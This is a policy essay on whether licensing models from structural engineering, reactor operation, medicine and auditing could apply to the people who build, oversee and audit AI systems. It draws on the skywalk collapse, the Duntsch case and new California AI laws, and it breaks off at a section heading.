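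Daniel Duncan was the engineer in direct charge of the structural work, and Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, put his seal on the drawings. When a technician at the firm asked about the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two, Duncan answered that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect testified that Duncan had told him the arrangement was safe. The court inferred that Duncan had never done the calculations needed to check this. Even the original connections fell short of the city's building code. Duncan said he had expected Havens to design the connections, but Havens thought the drawings showed that he had already designed them.

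The engineers had another chance to find the fault. Part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the engineers' firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to personally check every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory. About a year after the hotel was finished, the fourth-floor connections failed. According to NIST (2011), the federal standards institute, the most probable cause was that these connections could not carry enough load.

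Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both men guilty of gross negligence and misconduct. The board voted unanimously in January 1986 to revoke their licences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. It also revoked the firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld all three revocations in 1988. Other states could act on the same conduct, and the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) let Gillum surrender his registration there.

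The seal made it possible to hold one person responsible when blame could easily have been divided among several. Havens had proposed the change, Duncan had approved it and the architect had relied on him. Gillum still had to answer for Duncan's mistakes, because the law treated his seal as accepting responsibility for them. The commission also found Gillum himself grossly negligent for sealing a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had.

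But the seal did not prevent the collapse. Two licensed engineers missed or ignored a problem that a technician had noticed, and the technician had no power to stop the work. The engineers lost their licenses four and a half years after the collapse.

Gillum differs from the people in Elish's moral crumple zones because he had real control. He could have sent the drawings back, and the owner had paid his firm to check again. A custodian who has 29 seconds for each output has no such opportunity, even with a seal.

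### Why most company engineers need no licence

Gillum and Duncan needed licences because their firm sold engineering services to the public. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products or operations, a rule known as the industrial exemption. As a result, most people who design cars, phones and washing machines work without a licence, and many never take the first examination.

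The usual justification is that a company can judge its own engineers better than a member of the public can judge a consultant, and that lawsuits and product safety rules hold the company responsible for bad products. This justification is weaker when the people who would be hurt are not customers. Someone wrongly refused a benefit did not choose the model that flagged their claim, and may never learn that a model was used.

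If a state added AI engineering to its existing licensing law and kept the exemption, the law would miss most of the people it was presumably written for. The new licence would cover outside consultants but probably not the staff who train and maintain models at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A hospital employee who monitored a model for the hospital's own use might also be exempt.

Lawmakers can get around this by naming the jobs that need a licence, whoever the employer is. FINRA's rule for designers of trading algorithms already covers employees of brokerage firms. Federal law also requires licences for reactor operators, who work for the company that runs the plant. In aviation, by contrast, some company employees certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

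### The software examination that few people took

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The subject had no national exam, so the state board at first licensed experienced applicants based on their records. The following year, the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing because it thought the idea was premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable.

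The national examination began in 2013, after work by the Texas board and several engineering societies. By early 2018 NCEES had given it five times, to a total of 81 candidates. NCEES policy calls for a review when fewer than 50 people take an examination for the first time in two consecutive sittings. The reviewers recommended dropping the examination, and NCEES did so after April 2019.

Software engineering had fewer first-time candidates than other small disciplines. In April 2017 it had 15, compared with 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 in chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). In another year's results from NCEES, 10 of the 16 first-time candidates (63%) passed the software examination. Electrical power engineering had 1,608 first-time candidates that year.

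Tim Miller, who ran examination services at NCEES, told the NSPE that it was hard to get people to take the examination if state boards did not regulate the profession. Few software graduates were taking the FE examination either, and without it they could not go on to the PE. IEEE-USA, the American branch of a large engineering society, noted that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for the FE. Those who are ready for it can still take the PE examination in computer engineering.

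The low numbers are good evidence that people will not volunteer for a difficult examination that their employer does not ask for. They are much weaker evidence that software competence cannot be tested, since NCEES wrote a test and some candidates failed it. Too few people passed for anyone to learn whether licensed engineers wrote safer software, which is what an AI licensing body would most want to know.

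### The argument for licensing AI engineers

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, a 2023 essay for Lawfare, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma argued that AI engineering should become a profession like medicine or law. Engineers would need an approved degree and a licence. A body of AI engineers would write binding codes of conduct and discipline people who broke them, and injured people could sue individual engineers for malpractice.

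She argues that legislators cannot specify what makes a test of a model good rather than perfunctory, because the answer keeps changing, so she would leave that to the people who know the technology. She also expects a licence to help engineers refuse unsafe instructions, as it helps doctors, because a company that overrode the profession's rules would expose itself to liability. Written records of decisions, like a doctor's notes, would help an injured person find out where development went wrong.

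One objection is that engineers do not decide what a company builds. Sharma replies that hospital boards set budgets but cannot cut them so far that doctors would have to commit malpractice. Her comparison is weaker for a large AI model because hundreds of people may work on it. A doctor can usually identify the patient they treated, while an engineer who cleaned one part of the training data may not know what the finished model will do. Licensing would require someone to take responsible charge of work that no single person fully understands.

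The harder objection is that AI lacks a settled body of knowledge on which to test people. Sharma answers that medicine and law are also partly arts, and that standards can start by ruling out the worst practices. She thinks people who build models should at least understand the statistics behind them, and she points to methods for finding bias in data and to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This seems right, though incomplete. A first examination could cover statistics, the design of experiments, record-keeping and the duty to report a fault, all of which change slowly. Questions about particular models would quickly go out of date. On the civil engineers' schedule of five to seven years, an examination last revised in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, could still be in use today.

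In malpractice cases, Sharma would judge engineers by the customary standard of their profession, which protects a careful engineer from blame for bad luck. But where a few companies do most of the advanced work, that standard may be whatever those companies already do.

An AI engineer could honestly certify less with a seal than a structural engineer can. A structural drawing stays the same until somebody revises it, and an engineer can calculate whether a steel connection will hold. A company can freeze a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and an engineer could seal that file. But the system's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and what people ask of it, and no comparable calculation shows that it will behave well in all those conditions. The engineer could instead certify that a named version, with stated settings, had passed listed tests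 on a given date.

Sharma accepts that professions can use licences to keep competitors out and that malpractice insurance can become extortionate. She would have the licensing body define what counts as building AI, which keeps the definition flexible but lets the profession decide who may compete with it.

### Licensing the people who run reactors

A reactor operator watches a large, partly automatic system, recognises when something is wrong and acts in time, but does not design the plant or seal its drawings. A custodian's work with an AI system in service would be similar, apart from the stakes. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* reports about 3,600 active licensed operators at American power reactors.

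Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*, 1987) requires operators to hold a licence and people who direct them to hold a senior operator's licence. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, an operator must score at least 80% on a 75-question paper and pass a practical operating test. Senior operators answer 100 questions and must score at least 80% overall and at least 70% on the 25 questions specific to their grade.

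The plant's owner may write and mark the written exam and prepare the operating test, but the NRC must approve both beforehand and can take over the work. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and normally a session on a simulator. According to the Federal Register (2001), the simulator requirement dates from 1987, when the NRC also required applicants to make five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity on the real plant. Applicants may now make those changes on a simulator if it closely matches the plant and models the reactor's most recent load of fuel.

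A licence covers only the facility named in it. It expires after six years, or sooner if the holder leaves the employer. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction before returning to the controls.

Operators also requalify continuously, in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions, from routine shutdowns to broken steam lines. Operators must practise 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years. A real loss of coolant is so rare that most operators will never see one on shift, so they practise it in a simulator. This addresses the weakness that Evans and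 colleagues found in breast screening.

The NRC also decides how many licensed people must be present. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a plant needed one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1980 the NRC told plants to keep a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor was not in cold shutdown, which meant having at least two on site so that the shift supervisor could walk around the plant. A 1983 rule then set minimum crews for every shift. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, nobody may adjust other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

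The NRC has since loosened these rules for some new reactors through Part 53, a separate set of rules for new plants published on 30 March 2026. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains that applicants under Part 53 may propose their own minimum crews, because numbers devised for large water-cooled reactors could be too high or too low for other designs. Applicants must support the proposal with analysis and arrange for somebody with engineering expertise to help the crew when a problem falls outside its procedures and training. A professional engineer's licence is one way to qualify for that role, according to the eCFR.

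At one class of nuclear plant, anyone whose job may involve handling the controls automatically receives a general licence instead of an individual one, under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. The employer trains and examines these operators under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC can still suspend an individual. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* limits this arrangement to plants whose owners have shown that the plant meets its safety criteria without relying on human action and that no credible human mistake could disable its safety features.

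That principle seems sensible for AI too. A company that wanted lighter licensing for its custodians would first have to prove that safety did not depend on them. But the nuclear version is only months old, and the NRC is rewriting many of its other rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists final rules on reactor licensing and safety oversight for February and March 2027.

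### What happens when the model changes every few weeks

Several operator rules would transfer to AI with little change. A hospital or benefits office could limit the number of outputs per reviewer, require minimum hours on the system each quarter, and keep an engineer on call for cases the reviewer does not understand. Custodians could rehearse failures on a copy of the system disconnected from real patients or claimants. The copy might be more faithful than a reactor simulator, because it could run the same software as the original. But the list of failures to rehearse would be much less complete, since nobody has a catalogue of AI malfunctions comparable to the NRC's 27 items.

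Tying each licence to one AI system makes sense because a person who understands one system may misjudge another. But an operator whose licence ends with the job has less freedom to defy an employer than an engineer who can take a licence to another employer, and Sharma's protection for dissenters depends on that freedom. A portable basic licence, with a separate authorisation for each system, would preserve some of that freedom.

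The timing of reactor licensing would not work for AI at all. Reactors usually go 18 months to two years between refuellings, and their basic design lasts for decades. If a company updated a model every six weeks, a custodian on a two-year requalification cycle would see about 17 versions in one cycle. Even a quick check, such as measuring a reviewer's catch rate with planted faults as in the earlier example, would take ten working days, a third of the time before the next version.

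A licensing body could require a new test only after a significant change. But someone would have to decide which changes were significant, and the company would have a reason to call most of them minor. Duncan thought the second set of rods made no real difference. A small change to a model's training can likewise seem minor when it isn't, and there may be no way to calculate beforehand whether it is significant.

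The NRC's consent rule is a better starting point. A similar rule for AI could bar vendors from replacing a model until the custodian agreed, and the old version could stay in service while the custodian practised on the new one. This would delay updates, including those that fix faults, so the rule would need an exception for urgent repairs. Vendors would also have to keep old versions running for customers who were not ready to switch.

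## How doctors are licensed and disciplined

Medicine already combines a portable licence with separate permission to work in a particular place. An American doctor's licence covers medicine in general, so a newly licensed psychiatrist could lawfully operate on a spine. Hospitals prevent this by letting doctors perform only the kinds of procedure for which the hospital has granted them "privileges". A custodian with a general licence and an authorisation for each AI system would be in a similar position. In medicine, this arrangement works only if licensing boards and hospitals tell each other about bad doctors, which they often fail to do.

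### Getting and keeping a licence

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | A medical board in each state | The General Medical Council (GMC) |
| Entry examination | The three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination, or an equivalent for osteopathic doctors | The Medical Licensing Assessment, for students graduating since 2025, or a similar test for most doctors who trained abroad |
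| Supervised work first | At least a year of hospital residency in most states | A year as a provisionally registered doctor |
| Specialty | Certification by a specialty board, usually after three to seven years of residency | Entry on the GMC's specialist or GP register after further training |
| Staying licensed | Renewal every one to three years, with continuing education in most states | Yearly appraisal, and revalidation every five years |

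Certification is legally optional in the United States, but many hospitals and insurers require it. Continuing education is usually compulsory, and the requirements are fairly easy to meet. Texas, for instance, requires 48 hours every two years, and doctors can spend most of those hours on subjects they already know well.

Britain introduced revalidation in 2012. Each year a doctor discusses their work with an appraiser, usually another doctor, and brings evidence such as records of courses attended, complaints and serious incidents. Once every five years the evidence must include feedback from colleagues and, for doctors who see patients, from patients. A senior doctor known as a responsible officer, who often works for the same employer, then makes a recommendation to the GMC, which decides whether the licence continues.

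Revalidation does not require doctors to pass an examination or achieve a set standard of results. It does give someone senior a regular reason to look at each doctor's record, though that person can see only what the employer has noticed. Because AI models change so often, the yearly appraisal would probably be the more useful part to copy for custodians.

### The path of a complaint

Anyone may complain to a medical board, including a patient, a relative or another doctor. The Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* (2013) describes how the Texas board handled complaints then. The board could open a case only after receiving a written complaint, except against pain clinics and anaesthetists, where it could act on its own initiative. Staff had 45 days to decide whether to pursue a complaint, and they pursued about one in four. Investigators then subpoenaed hospital records and sent them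 to two volunteer doctors in the same specialty, and to a third if those two disagreed. The reviewers' recommendation went to the board's 12 doctors and seven members of the public.

The board received 6,000 to 8,000 complaints a year and took nine months on average to resolve one. Meanwhile the doctor could keep working, and the investigation stayed confidential. Since 2003 the board could also suspend a doctor without a hearing if the public was in continuing danger. But a staff member told the newspaper that this required evidence of a pattern, so one disastrous operation was not enough.

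Most American boards must prove that the misconduct more likely than not took place, the usual standard in civil lawsuits. Some, such as California's, have needed "clear and convincing" evidence to take away a licence. British tribunals required proof beyond reasonable doubt until 2008 and now use the more-likely-than-not standard. In Britain, a doctor and a lay person decide whether a case should go to a tribunal, which can suspend doctors or strike them off. The body that oversees the GMC can appeal if it finds the penalty too light. A separate tribunal can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months while the investigation continues.

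The Texas board spent months getting records and finding busy specialists to read them for little reward, so a lower standard of proof would not have removed most of the delay. A licensing body for AI custodians would also have difficulty finding reviewers, because many of the people best able to judge a case would work for the company involved or its competitors.

### Christopher Duntsch

The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients in the Dallas area over about two years. According to ProPublica's *Dr. Death*, 33 of them were injured during or after surgery, and two died in hospital.

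Duntsch had a genuine medical degree and doctorate, and he had completed a residency. But neurosurgeons normally perform about 1,000 operations in training, and hospital records that prosecutors later collected showed that he had performed fewer than 100. His supervisors still recommended him warmly. One of them, an old family friend, had invested in a company Duntsch founded. A licensing body for custodians could avoid part of this problem by using software logs to count the cases a trainee has handled, and by refusing references from people with money at stake.

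Duntsch began operating at Baylor Regional Medical Center in Plano in late 2011. Two surgeons who assisted him there were alarmed enough to leave the operating room. In February 2012 he operated on a friend, Jerry Summers, who woke up unable to move from the neck down. The hospital kept Duntsch from operating for about three weeks. His first patient after he returned, a schoolteacher named Kellie Martin, bled to death. Baylor then reviewed his cases and decided he had to leave, but it let him resign in April with a letter, negotiated by lawyers, that described all concerns about him as closed.

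The federal government runs the National Practitioner Data Bank so that hospitals can check a doctor's record before hiring them. Baylor did not report Duntsch to the data bank. ProPublica explains that the hospital had no duty to, because he had left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. WFAA, a Dallas television station, found that two thirds of Texas hospitals had never reported a doctor to the data bank.

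The medical board received its first complaint about Duntsch that summer. In July, Dallas Medical Center gave him temporary privileges while it finished checking his background. Robert Henderson, a neurosurgeon there, told the Texas Observer that Baylor had sent an email reporting no problems with him. Within days one patient, Floella Brown, was dying after Duntsch injured an artery, and another, Mary Efurd, could barely move her legs.

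Henderson operated on Efurd to repair the damage, and was so shocked by what he found that he asked the University of Tennessee whether Duntsch was an impostor. When he called the medical board, staff told him to fill in a complaint, which they would probably read in about 30 days. Henderson said the hospital dismissed Duntsch and reported him to the board. Doctors filed at least six more complaints over the next year. Duntsch kept operating elsewhere and injured more patients before the board suspended his licence in June 2013. A Texas court later sentenced him to life in prison.

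The hospitals and the board each left the problem to the other. Once Duntsch resigned, he was no longer Baylor's concern. The board relied on hospitals to police him while it investigated, but because the investigation was confidential, a hospital that looked him up saw a clean record. Neurosurgeons bring in millions of dollars, and lawsuits put little pressure on anyone. Texas had capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 2003, and a patient who sued a hospital had to prove malice, usually without access to the records that might show it.

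An AI licensing scheme could require employers to report any custodian who leaves while a safety concern is unresolved, whatever reason the custodian gives for resigning. The licensing body would also have to tell prospective employers when a serious case was open. That would be unfair to some people who had done nothing wrong, so the scheme would probably need a quick hearing to limit the damage to them.

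### How often boards act

Few cases are as extreme as Duntsch's, but boards often take no action against doctors whom others have already judged dangerous. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a study for Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations and suspensions. State boards took an average of 1,245 a year, or 0.81 per 1,000 licences. Ohio's board had the highest rate at 1.82, Texas's rate was 0.86, and Indiana's was the lowest at 0.17.

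Indiana's figure rests on only 16 actions in three years, but its underlying rate was probably no higher than about 0.27, so chance cannot explain the gap. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think doctors in Ohio are 11 times worse than doctors in Indiana, so they attribute the difference to the boards. That seems mostly right, though the data are rougher than the ranking suggests. They show no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, whereas the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 16 suspensions for that year. Some boards evidently report actions to the data bank late or not at all. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* describes similar unevenness in a second database, run by the boards' federation.

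Nobody knows what the right rate would be, so a better test is to look at doctors whom a hospital has already disciplined. Oshel and Steinbrook found 17,054 doctors whose privileges a hospital or similar organisation had restricted for more than 30 days. Only 51.8% of them had ever faced any action by a licensing board, even a reprimand. Among the 933 whom their peers had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, 54.1% had faced board action, and more than 400 had not.

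The boards could have read these reports. For $2.50 per doctor per year, the data bank will alert a board within 24 hours of any new report about a doctor the board has enrolled. A board with 32,000 licence holders would pay about $80,000 a year to enrol them all, but 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook want Congress to make the checks compulsory for boards, as they already are for hospitals.

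When boards do discipline doctors, it is often for poor care. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* examined 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence was the most common offence, at 28.7% of the total, and poor record-keeping accounted for another 14.9%. An AI licensing body might find poor record-keeping much easier to prove than negligence, because a missing test log is harder to dispute than a bad judgment.

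### A few doctors and many claims

Malpractice payments are another way to look for dangerous doctors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) analysed 66,426 claims paid against American doctors from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all doctors had at least two paid claims, and together they accounted for 32% of the total.

Some of this clustering would happen by luck. Spread over roughly 880,000 doctors, the claims come to about 0.075 each. If every doctor had the same risk and claims fell at random, the share belonging to doctors with two or more would be

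1 − e^(−0.075) ≈ 7%

The real share was more than four times as large. Specialty explains part of the difference, because neurosurgeons were four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another paid claim. *The detection, analysis, and significance of physician clustering* covered a longer period and found that 1.8% of doctors accounted for half of all paid claims over 25 years.

*Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared two consecutive five-year periods to see how well a doctor's record predicts later claims.

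| Paid claims in 2009–13 | Doctors | Share with a paid claim in 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% |
| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% |

The pattern was about the same in the 19 states that publish paid claims as in the rest, where lawyers generally can't look them up. This suggests that the cause isn't simply lawyers going after doctors who have paid before.

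Removing 1% of doctors would probably prevent less than a third of malpractice, because a board has to choose the doctors in advance, and Studdert and colleagues identified their 1% after the decade was over. If boards had revoked the licence of every doctor with two or more paid claims in the five years to the end of 2013, they would have removed 5,403 doctors. On Hyman and colleagues' figures, this would have prevented 5% to 8% of the paid claims in the next five years, even if the replacement doctors had none. About three quarters of the doctors removed would have had no further paid claims anyway.

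Hyman and colleagues therefore favour voluntary help after one paid claim, such as training in avoiding errors and discussing them with patients, and stronger measures after two. In Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016), Studdert hopes that hospitals would use such predictions to retrain and supervise doctors. He fears that they would instead dismiss the doctors and make them "someone else's problem", which is roughly what Baylor did with Duntsch.

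The case for revoking licences is stronger for doctors with many malpractice payments. Oshel and Steinbrook counted 9,837 doctors with five or more since 1990, and 75% had never faced board action. Some such doctors stop practising voluntarily. A later study discussed by Stanford Law School found that doctors who accumulate paid claims are more likely than their peers to leave practice.

This evidence exists only because somebody records payments under individual doctors' names. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* explains that insurers must report a payment made on behalf of an individual, but not one made on behalf of a group. If a hospital settles a case in its own name, the payment can stay off the doctor's record. AI companies would presumably settle most cases in their own names too, so a similar data bank for custodians could remain almost empty unless the law required companies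 to name the responsible person.

### What AI custody lacks

Medical discipline depends heavily on patients who know who treated them and that something went wrong. A Universal Credit claimant whose advance is delayed cannot name the people who maintain the model. A licensing body that relied on public complaints would therefore hear very little about bad custodians. It would need reports from custodians' colleagues, just as Duntsch's colleagues did most to stop him. It would also need the power to open cases on its own initiative, which the Texas board mostly lacked.

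Hospitals also record what happens to patients afterwards. Surgeons know roughly how often a routine operation goes wrong, so 33 injuries in 37 patients would stand out to anyone who saw the whole list. Records of AI custodians' work can be more detailed than hospital records, because software can log every output, every approval and the seconds spent on each. But often nobody finds out whether an approval was right, and without that information a careless custodian's log looks much like a careful one's, apart from shorter review times. Planting known faults in the outputs would provide some of that information by showing whether custodians catch them.

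The doctor's duty to the patient may be the hardest thing to copy. It applies even when a hospital pays the doctor's salary, and the patient can enforce it in court. A custodian's main duty is to the employer. The law could create a duty to everyone the system affects, but those people may want different things. Honest claimants want fewer delays, while taxpayers want the department to catch more fraud, and a custodian has no obvious way to serve both. A narrower duty to report known faults, and to stop a system that is plainly failing, would be easier to define and enforce.

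### California builds on existing licences

A doctor or nurse who oversees an AI system already has a patient and a duty to that patient. California relied on this in AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to Azra Bihorac's article *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the act requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. It also bars AI from independently doing work legally reserved for licence holders.

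The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which examined a July version of the bill, says existing regulators would enforce it. The board would deal with doctors who broke the rules, and expected only minor costs unless it had to go to court. California already allowed only humans to hold a medical licence, so its approach differs from that of Utah's prescribing pilots. The state's hospitals had opposed the bill unless amended, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the final version.

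Other licensed professions are getting similar rules. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a measure that forbids lawyers from handing core legal work entirely to AI.

Clinicians who are free to disagree with an AI system may still fail to notice when they should. Assemblymember Bonta, AB 1979's author, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. The law would do more if "reasonable steps" came to include giving clinicians enough time for each case and regularly measuring how many errors they catch.

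Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) says an April version would also have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the output. That argument makes the health worker a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

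In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. The objection is reasonable, because a labour official is poorly placed to judge whether a nurse was right to ignore an alarm. A medical or nursing board would know more, but if it took nine months over each case, as the Texas board did, it would be little help to someone who had just lost their job. Nonalgorithmic notes that the message did not discuss the liability provision. For now, Californian clinicians who override an AI must rely on existing employment law for protection. If they follow its bad advice, the developer may blame them in court.

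## Who may audit AI under new American rules

AI auditors need not have passed any examination, whereas clinicians who oversee an AI system have at least passed one in medicine or nursing. In 2026 several American legislatures considered who should be allowed to audit AI. Illinois passed a law in July that requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two California laws. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). None of these laws requires individual auditors to take an examination.

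### California's register

California's Government Operations Agency must put an AI Auditor Registry on its website by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A covered audit is a check of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a firm hired to confirm that a developer follows its framework would be doing a covered audit. A journalist who tests a product from the outside usually would not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis, mentions ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. The reporters studied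 the software's predictions, not its maker's internal controls, so they would not have had to register. Costanza-Chock and colleagues raised the worry in 2022 that formal recognition of auditors would shut out journalists and academics, and this narrow definition removes some of that worry.

Read literally, the law might require a developer's own compliance team to register before conducting covered audits but give it no way to do so. The ban applies to any "person", but the register is for AI auditors, whom the law defines as people or firms that assess AI on behalf of someone else. Legislators probably did not intend this result, and the agency can clarify the rule by regulation.

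To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and provides:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, with trade secrets removed if it wishes

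The law requires no examination, degree or minimum experience. Applicants with no certifications can leave that line of the application blank. A registered firm must assign people who "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for the audit, but the firm decides whether they do. The agency could still add an examination later, because it can adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence.

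AB 1405 therefore amounts to licensure without the test of competence.

Auditors must display their registration number on all their advertising, where clients may mistake it for a mark of state approval. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement by the state, but the law does not require that statement on the advertisements.

The registration fee could also keep out small auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the full estimate and all 189 organisations in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' catalogue registered, each would pay about $26,000 to $53,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford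 this, but a small charity that audits two or three systems a year probably could not.

### The audit report and the auditor's independence

A registered auditor must give the client a report on what the audit covered and found, how the client might fix each deficiency, and whether the client followed its own safety rules. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law, and keep the supporting documents for ten years.

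The report must also describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access available. This could do a lot of good, because contract auditors often lack the access they need, and having to report the gaps gives them a reason to ask for more. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

The independence rules bar auditors from having any interest or relationship, other than the audit fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. An auditor also may not assess a system or control that it materially designed, built or ran for the client. This puts into law the separation between maintaining and auditing that a licence for custodians would need.

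Legislators weakened the rules on auditors going to work for companies they have audited. The 2025 draft barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone who gives a company a favourable report can apply to work there as soon as the audit ends.

The looser rule has an advantage because few people can audit an advanced model, the companies that build such models are their obvious employers, and a year's exclusion might persuade many of them never to audit. But an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to be lenient long before negotiations start, and a rule about negotiations cannot prevent that. A shorter gap of three or six months might have been a reasonable compromise.

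The final version also narrows the rule for people who leave a company and then audit it. The draft would have barred auditors from examining any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars only individuals whose job at the company involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. A former salesperson could start auditing the company immediately. An engineer who built a safety control could apparently audit that control for a new employer 13 months after leaving, unless the general ban on impaired independence applied.

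AB 1405 has separate provisions for accountants. A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows the profession's code of conduct and standards automatically satisfies the independence rules. Its audit report also satisfies the rules on contents if it covers the required subjects. Accountants will be the only group of registrants whose members have all passed a demanding exam, though that exam has little or nothing to do with machine learning.

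### Complaints and removal

Any member of the public can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to contest the removal or correct the violation.

When the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The Board can already discipline accountants, so an accountant risks losing a licence that took years to earn. An auditor from another background risks losing only the registration, and can still do any AI work that is not a covered audit without it.

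The complaint system has some of the weaknesses that let Christopher Duntsch keep performing surgery in Texas. The law provides for an investigation after a complaint but does not mention opening one without a complaint. Few outsiders will know enough to complain, because they have no right to see the audit, and a company that has received a clean report has no reason to complain. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to report problems, and the law sensibly forbids auditors from silencing or retaliating against them.

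A client who looks up an auditor may not learn about complaints against it. The agency must keep misconduct reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and must share them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. But the information it must publish is mostly what the auditor supplied. The application form has no question about past removals, so a firm that the agency had removed could perhaps return under a new name. The agency could prevent this by adding one.

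AB 1405 also sets no specific penalty for auditing without registering. The Attorney General could probably sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but a stated fine would make the registration requirement easier to enforce.

### A higher tier under SB 813

SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for designating them and the procedure for suspending them. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and supply documents that let the agency verify this information.

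The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists what the agency must at least consider:

- whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment
- whether it employs or engages people with sufficient technical expertise
- whether it manages conflicts of interest and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment
- whether it is free of the assessed company's control

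An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment must not depend on the result. These criteria come closer to a test of competence than anything in AB 1405. However, they apply to organisations, not individuals, so someone who knows little about AI could still sign a report if enough colleagues knew more. The agency has also not yet decided what "sufficient" expertise means.

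The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take into account failure to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity belongs on the list because an auditor with access to an unreleased model is an attractive target for thieves.

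Every year an IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a summary of its standards and methods, any changes to its application, and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. The IVO need not report how many systems it assessed, how many did not meet its standards, or whether any it approved later caused harm. Without this information, it would be difficult to tell whether an IVO is too lenient.

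No developer has to hire an IVO. SB 813 states that it does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating AI in California, so designation is closer to certification than to licensure.

### From legal protection to evidence in court

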